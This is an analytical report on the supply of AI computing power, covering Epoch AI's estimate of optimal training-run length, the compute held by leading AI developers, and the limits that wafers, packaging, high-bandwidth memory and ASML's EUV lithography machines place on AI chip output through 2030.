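A developer who starts a training run today is stuck with today's methods and, to some extent, today's chips. Waiting would let the developer start with better ones. Epoch AI used this trade-off to estimate the longest training run that makes sense, assuming that each year algorithmic efficiency improves 3x and computing power per dollar improves 1.35x, for a combined gain of 4.05x.

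Suppose the release date is fixed and the run lasts *L* years. The developer then works with methods and hardware that are *L* years old at release, so the value of the run is proportional to:

*L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

This is highest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. A four-month run achieves about 80% of the maximum and an 18-month run 70%. Exceeding the optimal length by a few months loses little, since a one-year run still achieves 94%.

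The best length for a training run depends more on algorithms than on chips. It would be about a year if algorithmic efficiency improved 2x per year, and less than six months at 6x. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The model is based on smooth progress, but in practice new chips and methods arrive in jumps. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the calculation because developers can add new chips during a run.

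The estimate that training runs lengthen 1.4x per year comes from 38 models released since 2020 and has a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval for the date is August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x per year to 3.6x (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. At the rates since 2020, their share looks smaller, about a fifth, because 1.4x is about half a doubling per year and 5x is 2.3 doublings.

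### Who uses the chips

Five developers probably use the most compute, and together they use less than half of the world's supply, or at most about half if chips take long to install:

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Share of 16 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5x | 11% |
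| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8x | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7x | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0x | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 3.1x | 4% |
| Total | 1.5 | 6.1 | – | 4.2x | 38% |

Their combined compute grew 4.2x in a year when the stock tripled. The evidence behind the rows varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to chips using Nvidia's sales in each period. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For 2024 the two methods agree less well, at 0.51 and 0.38 million. If the higher figure is right, OpenAI's compute grew only about 3.3x in 2025.

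The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon's Indiana campus, which serves Anthropic, alone has 470,000 H100e of chips, so the total is at least plausible. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest of the five because nearly all of the company's chips are in two large data centres that its parent, SpaceX, has described in some detail.

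Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they own far more compute than their AI laboratories use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of all the chips sold. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of these were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those, which gives the 1.58 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but has not said how much of either half goes to DeepMind's models. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and used perhaps half of them to choose the posts and advertisements shown on its social networks.

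A developer can also gain compute by renting existing chips from another company. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion per month. Colossus 1 alone equals almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the world's compute and lowered SpaceXAI's without changing the total.

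### How long shares can keep rising

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing 3x per year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Their compute may be growing even faster than their spending, since a dollar usually buys more compute each year, although the higher rents of 2026 work against this.

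Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a simple case. Two companies start with 20% of the stock and grow 4x per year, while the total grows 3x. Their share then rises by a factor of 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. With slower growth of the total, they run out of room much sooner:

| Years from the start | Share if the total grows 3x per year | Share if the total grows 2.5x | Share if the total grows 2.25x |
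|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% | 63% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% | over 100% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% | – |
| 5 | 84% | – | – |

At Dean's 2.25x, the two companies pass 80% of the world's compute after 2.4 years and would need every AI chip in the world after 2.8. Their share reaches any given level in half the time it takes in Epoch AI's case, because 4 ÷ 2.25 is the square of 4 ÷ 3. The 2.5x column is closest to the growth that sales data now suggest for the coming years. At that rate, counting from the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 80% of the world's compute by the end of 2028.

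In practice their growth would slow well before that. Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run their main businesses, and DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI also want more compute. If the five developers together start with 38% of the total and their share keeps growing as it did in 2025, it reaches 100% in about three years.

Once shares level off, sustaining 4x annual growth would require the whole industry to grow 4x per year, which Epoch AI thinks would mean more than doubling its capital spending every year. Otherwise, with run length also near its limit, growth in training compute would slow from 5x per year to something like 2.5x, the same rate as the chip supply, perhaps by the end of the decade. Putting more chips into a single run could still bring one-off gains.

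## How wafers, packaging and memory limit the number of AI chips

An AI chip, as sold to data centres, is a module with one or more processors and several stacks of memory side by side on a shared base. The processors and memory come from different factories, and a packaging plant joins them. Packaging limited output in 2023 and 2024. It was still in short supply by late 2026, but buyers were also short of memory and wafers, which Dean had expected to be plentiful until the end of 2027.

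### From silicon wafer to finished module

A processor starts as part of a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and then etch material away or add more. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3 nm process ("3 nm" is the name of a generation, not the size of any part). Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the early 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks and thousands of steps in all. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and Samsung and Intel make the rest.

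SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in their own factories. They make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then thin the chips and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A company can't quickly turn a processor factory into a memory factory, because the two need different mixes of machines.

In packaging, TSMC places the processors and memory stacks on a silicon base called an interposer, whose fine wiring carries data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, combines two processors with eight memory stacks. TSMC dominates this kind of packaging too, though its Taiwanese rivals SPIL and Powertech are expanding and Intel offers a competing method called EMIB-T.

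The last step is testing, which takes longer with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from October 2026, puts the test time for Blackwell at three to four times that of Hopper, the H100's generation. Rubin may take up to seven times as long as Hopper. At seven times, a plant that tested 700 Hopper chips a day could test only 100 Rubin chips a day with the same machines.

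| Step | Main companies | Time to add capacity | Main obstacles in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 2–3 years for a new factory | Cleanroom space, late machines |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years for a new factory | Cleanroom space |
| Packaging | TSMC, SPIL, Powertech, Intel | Up to 8 months for machines, longer with a new building | Late machines, larger modules |
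| Testing | Packaging companies and test specialists | Up to 8 months for machines | Longer tests |

A module also needs smaller parts that can run short. *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that a Broadcom manager named lasers and printed circuit boards as two such parts early in 2026. Broadcom is also opening a plant in Singapore for substrates, the boards under the finished package, because these have been a bottleneck.

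### Why high-bandwidth memory takes so much silicon

An AI processor can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, so the speed of this connection matters as much as the amount of memory. One stack of HBM4, the type in Rubin, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits per second. With 8 bits to a byte:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes per second

The stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge. Patel estimates that ordinary DDR5 memory would fit only 64 to 128 data lines in the same space and deliver 64 to 128 billion bytes per second, 20 to 40 times less than the stack. Edge space is scarce because a single processor measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres and also needs room along its edges for connections to other chips.

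This speed requires a lot of silicon. A wafer of HBM holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. One reason is that each memory chip in the stack needs thousands of vertical metal connections and extra circuits to drive the data lines, which take up area that could have held memory cells. Another is that one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of being good, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks would work. At 97% per layer, those figures would fall to 69% and 61%.

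Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked whether AI agents that work alone for hours could use slower, ordinary memory, which would provide up to four times as many bits per wafer. Dylan Patel doubted that this would help much, because the processor's arithmetic units would sit idle while they waited for data, and customers with the most valuable tasks pay for speed. He argued that Anthropic could already sell a slower version of its models at a much lower price but doesn't because hardly anyone wants one.

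### What one gigawatt of Rubin chips requires

For a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin chips, Patel estimates that manufacturers need:

- about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm
- about 6,000 wafers at 5 nm
- about 170,000 wafers of DRAM

Almost three-quarters of these wafers are for memory. Patel also expected data centres in the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. If all of that capacity used Rubin chips, it would take 1.1 million 3 nm wafers and 3.4 million memory wafers. If memory makers could supply only 2.55 million, that would be enough for 15 gigawatts, and a quarter of the processors would have no memory.

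SemiAnalysis estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

### Why factories respond slowly

Chipmaking machines need a cleanroom, a hall where the air is completely replaced every three seconds to keep dust levels low. Patel considers cleanroom space the biggest limit on chip production in 2026 and 2027. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, but a chip factory takes two to three years to build.

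Memory makers were short of cleanrooms partly because, after the last glut, they lost money in 2023 and stopped building new factories. In 2024 SemiAnalysis argued that reasoning models would need much more memory, because a model stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written so far. By Patel's account, memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and the companies waited another three to six months before starting to build. He therefore expected no significant new memory factories before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

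TSMC is cautious for similar reasons. Patel says the company prefers to reserve capacity for ordinary server processors, whose sales grow more slowly but more steadily than those of AI chips. Nvidia still got most of the 3 nm supply because it ordered early and accepted contracts it could not cancel. Google asked for more capacity later in 2025, after demand for its models jumped, but in Patel's reconstruction TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

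Chipmakers that want to expand have to wait for machines. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that by July 2026 the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. Delivery reportedly used to take three to six months and now takes as many as eight. TSMC usually bargains hard with its suppliers but reportedly placed its 2026 orders at existing prices, so it seems to care more about getting the machines on time than about paying a lower price.

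TSMC's chief executive, Wei, told reporters in June that the makers of these machines blame their own suppliers, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. The missing parts include memory chips, capacitors and power-management chips, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了 幽默點名 ASML 、應材等給足設備*. AI companies building data centres have bought much of the supply of these parts for years ahead, which is delaying some of the machines needed to make more AI chips.

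### Supply in late 2026

TSMC had $46.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expected full-year sales to grow 44% and planned to invest $60–64 billion.

TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. As a result, the share of its sales from 3 nm rose from 25% in the first quarter to 33% in the third, while the share from 5 nm fell from 36% to 28%. Total sales in Taiwan dollars grew by about a third over the same period, so revenue from 3 nm grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, while revenue from 5 nm hardly changed. Some of the 3 nm increase may come from higher prices or a different mix of products, so the number of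 wafers may have grown less.

Nearly 20 TSMC factories are under construction, but few will help with 3 nm before 2028. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) gives the dates Wei announced in October: the third quarter of 2027 for the second factory in Arizona, the first half of 2028 for a new 3 nm factory in Tainan, and 2028 for the second factory in Japan. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. Patel thought in early 2026 that 2 nm suited only phone chips so far and that AI chips would follow. The 2 nm process can already ease the shortage indirectly, because Apple is moving its phone chips to it and freeing up 3 nm lines.

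In June Wei promised shareholders that TSMC would keep its prices stable (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time before...'*). By October there were reports that it might raise packaging prices by up to 20% and advanced wafer prices by 5–10% in 2027. Customers who wanted more than their allotted capacity might pay up to 25% more. TSMC has not confirmed these increases. They would be small for such a scarce product, and as long as prices stay below what buyers would pay, TSMC has to ration its wafers.

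Wei joked about the rationing on 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for a fifth factory in Arizona. Wei told customers that there were no more wafers to share, then pointed out the heads of the machine makers in the audience and told them to talk to those executives instead. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, recalled that when he asked Wei for more capacity as a good friend, Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were good friends too, according to UDN's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*.

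Broadcom's statements to investors are a little less bleak. In September Tan said the company had secured enough supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and to double it again in 2028, according to *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Demand for 2027 exceeded even that supply. But Tan also said Broadcom could "ship significantly more" and worried that customers might not install the chips on time, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026). The availability of finished data centres seemed to concern Broadcom almost as much as the supply of wafers.

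The memory shortage is clearest in prices. SK Hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue 4.3 times as high as a year earlier and kept 80% of it as operating profit. Its DRAM shipments rose only about 10% from the previous quarter, but its DRAM prices rose almost 30%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Higher prices therefore accounted for most of the quarterly growth in DRAM revenue.

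SK Hynix, which supplies almost half of the world's HBM, says customers want twice as much as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). The company expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 and describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, though this includes orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These contracts are better evidence than the forecast, because SK Hynix benefits when buyers expect a long shortage.

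These contracts typically last five years and keep prices within an agreed range, which lowers the risk that new factories will lack customers. SK Hynix planned to have its M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of a new site at Yongin in full operation in 2027. It still checks whether customers can pay for what they say they want before deciding how much to build.

### Packaging growth against the forecast of 1.65x

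Dean assumed that packaging capacity would double every year and that harder products would cut the gain to 1.65x. The industry estimates that Nenni posted cover 2024 and 2025, and Tom's Hardware gives newer ones for 2026 and 2027:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's packaging capacity (wafers per month) | 37,500 | 70,000 | 106,000 | 227,000 (target) |
| Growth in one year | – | 1.9x | 1.5x | 2.1x |
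| Dean's assumption for capacity | – | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Dean's assumption after the penalty for harder products | – | 1.65x | 1.65x | 1.65x |

None of these capacity figures comes from TSMC, and the two sets of estimates may use slightly different counting methods. Combined, they imply capacity growth of 1.7x per year from 2024 to 2026, less than the doubling that Dean assumed. If TSMC meets the 2027 target, the three-year average will be 1.8x. Dividing that by Dean's penalty of 1.2 gives 1.5x, so the forecast of 1.65x is about midway between the rates with and without the penalty.

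The evidence on the penalty is mixed. In 2025 the industry sold about 2.6 times as much AI compute as in 2024. If chips became 1.35x more efficient, as Dean assumed, the chip area sold grew about 1.9x, the same as packaging capacity, which implies no penalty. This calculation is rough, but yields have also been good. TSMC reports that over 98% of its largest packages work, and SK Hynix calls its HBM4 yields fairly stable.

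The longer tests support the opposite conclusion, and so do larger packages. The industry measures package size in reticles, the area a lithography machine can expose at once (26 × 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres). TSMC's largest packages in mass production are 5.5 reticles, and it plans a 9-reticle version, then a 14-reticle version in 2028 with up to 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 14 of the 5.5-reticle packages but only 5 of the 14-reticle ones. The number of modules can therefore grow much more slowly than the number of packaging wafers. This matters less for Dean's forecast, which counts chip area, because a larger package also holds more silicon.

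Other companies are adding capacity that these figures leave out. An unnamed industry executive said Nvidia is lending SPIL billions of dollars to expand, according to NDTV. Powertech and Broadcom plan a joint plant in Singapore that could start production in 2028. GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC from the first half of 2028. Most of this capacity will come too late to affect the number of chips in 2027.

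### Did wafers run short before 2028?

In April 2025 Dean thought it very unlikely that wafer supply would limit AI chip production in the next three years. By December 2025 TSMC's chief executive was describing its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand (Semicon Leaders Asia, *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply*, 2025). Customers often ask for more than they need when they expect rationing, so the true gap was probably smaller. But both TSMC and its customers continued to complain of shortages throughout 2026, and Dean's prediction now looks wrong.

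Dean probably underestimated how many wafers an AI data centre needs. Dean expected AI to need at most about 40% of the 2.5 million wafers that TSMC's N5 and N3 lines made in 2023. The same forecast has AI data centres drawing 29 gigawatts in 2026 and 62 in 2027. If Rubin chips supplied all of the 33 extra gigawatts, Patel's figures imply:

33 × (55,000 + 6,000) ≈ 2.0 million wafers

That is 80% of the 2023 output, twice Dean's upper estimate. Dean counted only the AI chips, which may explain part of the difference. Nvidia's Rubin systems also contain general-purpose processors and network chips, mostly made at 3 nm.

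Dean also treated the N5 and N3 lines as one pool, although nine-tenths of the wafers for Rubin must be 3 nm. Apple used most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025, and Amazon's server processors need it too. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to use around 70% of that capacity by 2027.

Chip sales in 2025 were above Dean's forecast. Wafers still became scarce because demand grew even faster than supply, and because TSMC expanded packaging quickly enough for other limits to matter.

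Wafers and memory are probably both close to limiting the industry's output of AI chips, with packaging not far behind, but it is hard to say which is the limit now. Broadcom says it has secured memory and substrates as well as wafers for its targets, so it might be able to make more chips if it got more wafers. A company without spare memory could not, and SK Hynix can meet only half of the demand for its HBM.

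The main constraint on AI computing power has changed several times since 2023. At first it was packaging, but in 2025 many companies worried more about electricity and data centres. Late that year Epoch AI pointed to HBM, and in 2026 a lack of cleanrooms limited production of both wafers and memory. Patel argues that packaging and power were easier to expand than chip factories. Until recently, chip makers could also shift production from phones and personal computers to AI. They are running out of production to shift now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

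The new factories due in 2027 and 2028 should relieve the cleanroom shortage at about the time Dean expected wafers to become a problem. Patel expects the limit by then to be the number of lithography machines ASML can build for those factories.

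## How lithography machines could cap chip output by 2030

New chip factories need lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, and estimates that those in place in 2030 could make enough AI chips each year to fill 200 gigawatts of data centres. The real limit would be lower, because chips for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers need the same machines.

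### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto a wafer at a much smaller size. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer.

To make this light, the machine releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it enough to give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. According to Patel, each machine has about 18 mirrors. Heffernan (2026) reports in *AI Is Being Powered by Tech That Looks Almost Alien* that the makers polish them to within tens of picometres, which is less than the width of an atom.

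The mask and the wafer sit on stages that move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity, while the light sweeps across one small field of the wafer. The machine repeats this dozens of times to cover the whole wafer, which completes one pass. A 3 nm wafer requires about 70 masks, and about 20 of them need EUV. Dozens of other steps come between one pass and the next, and each new pattern has to line up with the last to within about 3 nanometres.

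### Why only ASML makes them, and why it expands slowly

ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers began using them for commercial production only in 2019 (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers. A rival would have to develop the machine, find or create suppliers for it, and then spend years working with chipmakers to make it reliable.

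The same network makes it hard for ASML to expand. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and mirrors come from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes the most important mirrors. Each machine uses 18 mirrors, so 65 machines a year need only 1,170, which is closer to craft work than to mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and they are too specialised for Zeiss to quickly replace them or add more. ASML spends many months assembling and testing each machine in the Netherlands, taking it apart, flying it to the customer in several planes, and then building and testing it again.

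Suppliers' caution also slows expansion. Patel says most suppliers have lived through booms and busts and don't believe the forecasts of AI demand. Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than AI companies need, and companies further down the supply chain plan for fewer still.

ASML has missed ambitious targets before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes a plan to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but ASML shipped 44 that year. SemiAnalysis had doubted that demand would reach 90, so the shortfall doesn't prove that ASML couldn't build them.

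### From machines to gigawatts

Patel's calculation starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 55,000 wafers at 3 nm need 20 EUV passes each:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

With the 5 nm wafers and the memory, he arrives at about 2 million. The remaining 0.9 million passes are spread over 176,000 wafers, or about five per wafer. Patel then assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers per hour and runs 90% of the time:

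75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes per year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

He rounds this up to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years, while the gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion.

For the number of machines, Patel starts with the 250 to 300 already in use in early 2026. He adds 70 for that year and 80 for the next, with yearly output rising to about 100 by 2030. If output rises evenly, this makes 680 to 730 machines, so his total of 700 is sound:

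700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts per year

If AI gets half the machines' time, the limit falls to 100 gigawatts. Both limits are slightly too high for the calendar year 2030, because machines that arrive during the year can't work for all of it. The roughly 600 machines in place at the end of 2029 could make 170 gigawatts of AI chips a year, or 85 if AI gets half their time.

The machine speed is the weakest number in the calculation. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), three times as many as Patel assumes. At that speed, one gigawatt of chips would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could make more than 600 gigawatts of chips a year. Patel doesn't explain the difference. Many installed machines are older and slower, and manufacturers quote speeds for a fairly light exposure.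 Difficult layers need more light, which takes more time.

A rough check against 2025 supports the lower speed. *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a study by the energy data company Enverus, estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025. That equals the work of 50 to 75 machines, which would have made 14 to 21 gigawatts of AI chips at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, or at least 45 gigawatts at 1.1. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026. If that capacity grew 2.2x to 3.4x during 2025, 16 to 21 gigawatts of it were new, which is close to the output at the lower speed and far below the output at the higher one. The check is weaker if Enverus assumed a similar speed to work out AI's share.

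Enverus is much more pessimistic than Patel about 2030. It expects AI's share of EUV passes to reach only about 30% and AI chip output that year to be 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35. It reasons that other customers have already reserved the existing capacity, so AI can grow only as new machines arrive. But AI is already taking capacity from phones, and Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2026. Even if Enverus leaves out the power used by cooling and other equipment, its forecast looks too low.

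### The slowdown forecast in Europe 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2031, more than ten times the capacity at the start of 2026. It projects that yearly growth will fall from 3.4x in the past to around 2.2x in mid-2026 and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because EUV lithography machines will limit chip output.

The 1.25x comes from the last step of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a maximum, rather than from a count of machines. An earlier draft of the forecast started from an unpublished AI Futures Project estimate of 300 gigawatts by 2030, down from the project's April 2025 estimate of 435. The draft then used the curve to add one more year and arrived at 373 gigawatts, which is 1.24 times 300.

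Europe 2031 checks the result against the capacity of lithography machines. It calculates that the machines could make 780–870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards, or 390–430 gigawatts if they spent half their time on AI chips. Patel's yearly figures add up to about 740 gigawatts for 2026 to 2030, so the 780–870 range is plausible, if a little high.

The forecast requires 343 gigawatts of new AI chips, which would take 39–44% of lithography machines' capacity. That is about twice AI's share in 2025, according to Enverus. If AI's share averaged 30%, the machines could produce only 230–260 gigawatts of AI chips. Europe 2031 calls its limit conservative, but the forecast still depends on AI chips displacing many other products.

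Europe 2031's growth rates are in gigawatts, so comparing them with Dean's 2.25x in H100e means allowing for the yearly gain in work per watt, about 1.4x. Pilz and colleagues measured a slightly lower rate of 1.34x in AI supercomputers, which Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, also uses. Multiplying by these two rates gives:

| Growth per year in Europe 2031 | In gigawatts | In H100e |
|---|---|---|
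| Mid-2026 | 2.2x | about 3x |
| Average from 2026 to 2031 | 1.5–1.65x | about 2–2.3x |
| 2031 | 1.25x | about 1.7x |

The average growth rate depends on whether the 373 gigawatts refer to the start or the end of 2031. Measured in H100e, it is probably near the lower end, because a fleet that grows more slowly contains more old chips. The forecast's average is still close to Dean's 2.25x, though growth is faster at first and slower later.

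The conversion from power to H100e doesn't fit the historical growth rate of 3.4x. Europe 2031 links its growth rates to a chart of power use, but 3.4x growth in power would mean more than 4.5x growth in H100e, and Epoch AI puts the average growth in H100e since 2022 at only 3.3x. The 3.4x figure may already be measured in H100e, or it may cover a different period.

The limit on machines does matter if 2.25x annual growth continues to 2030. The industry sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, and at that rate it would sell 750 million in 2030. OpenAI's fleet had about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If that figure improved by 1.34x to 1.4x per year, new chips would provide 3.9 to 4.8 million H100e per gigawatt in 2030. The 750 million would then need 155 to 190 gigawatts, more than three-quarters of what Patel's 700 machines could make. Dean did not expect 2.25x growth to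 last that long and forecast slower chip production after 2027.

The AI Futures Project has since published a new scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreement. The project also lists a supplement on compute, but a projection of compute under such an agreement would differ from a forecast of what the supply chain can deliver without one.

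### More machines and faster machines

ASML is already expanding faster than Patel expected. In March 2026 he thought even a very aggressive expansion would bring output to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. In July ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

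By October, ASML said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would no longer fully meet demand, and it is looking for ways to build more in 2028. Customers are ordering machines for 2028, and some have asked about 2029 and 2030. This weakens Patel's argument that suppliers don't believe in AI demand, though the practical obstacles remain. ASML is investing about $2.2 billion in buildings and equipment in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* (2026), and is recruiting worldwide because it has nearly exhausted the labour market around its headquarters.

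More machines raise the limit only slowly, because most of the machines of 2030 will date from earlier years. The following table starts with 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and keeps Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt, except in the last row:

| Assumption | Machines at the end of 2030 | Yearly limit if all make AI chips | Limit with half their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 GW | 100 GW |
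| ASML's plan to 2028, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 216 GW | 108 GW |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then 30% more each year | 864 | 247 GW | 123 GW |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then 110 a year, with every machine 13% faster | 755 | 244 GW | 122 GW |

ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers per hour instead of 230, an improvement of 13%. Speeding up every machine by that much would help almost as much as two more years of 30% growth in production. Patel left such improvements out of his estimate for simplicity. He also mentions that ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. This would shorten the exposures, but the stages would still need time to move the wafer, so the machines would be less than twice as fast.

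New models alone can't speed up the whole fleet by 2030, but ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in factories. Tom's Hardware reports that strong demand for these upgrades helped push ASML's service revenue about €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026. An upgrade needs no new cleanroom and takes effect much sooner than a new machine. Upgrades are probably the quickest way to raise the limit before 2030, although it is unclear how much the older machines can gain.

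Some of the gain from faster machines will go into making more complicated chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects chips to need more and more exposures (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). A 13% rise in the number of EUV passes per gigawatt would cancel out the gain.

ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, print finer lines than standard ones and can sometimes do in one pass what would otherwise take several. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has begun using them for some laptop processors. High-NA machines will probably have little effect on AI processors before 2030, because TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030 or 2031. Memory could benefit earlier, since Samsung intends to use them for DRAM from 2028.

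### Older factories

Chipmakers can also avoid EUV by using older processes. A 7 nm factory can make chips using only DUV machines by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that TSMC's 7 nm lines could supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of AI chips. These chips would be worse, but perhaps still useful. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third as many as the newer B100.

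The estimate of 50 to 100 gigawatts seems high. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that 7 nm capacity was about 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. If a gigawatt took 55,000 wafers, as it does at 3 nm, that capacity would be enough for about 33 gigawatts a year, and only if the factories stopped making everything else.

Dylan Patel objected that the gap between old and new chips is much larger than the gap in their peak speeds. Large models run on many chips at once; the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 160 to serve one of its models. Data moves inside a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second, but at only about one terabyte per second between neighbouring chips and a tenth of that between racks. Smaller, weaker chips must exchange more data over these slow connections. When Chinese models run at 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second, Nvidia's Blackwell generation outperforms the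 older Hopper by a factor of about 20, though its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

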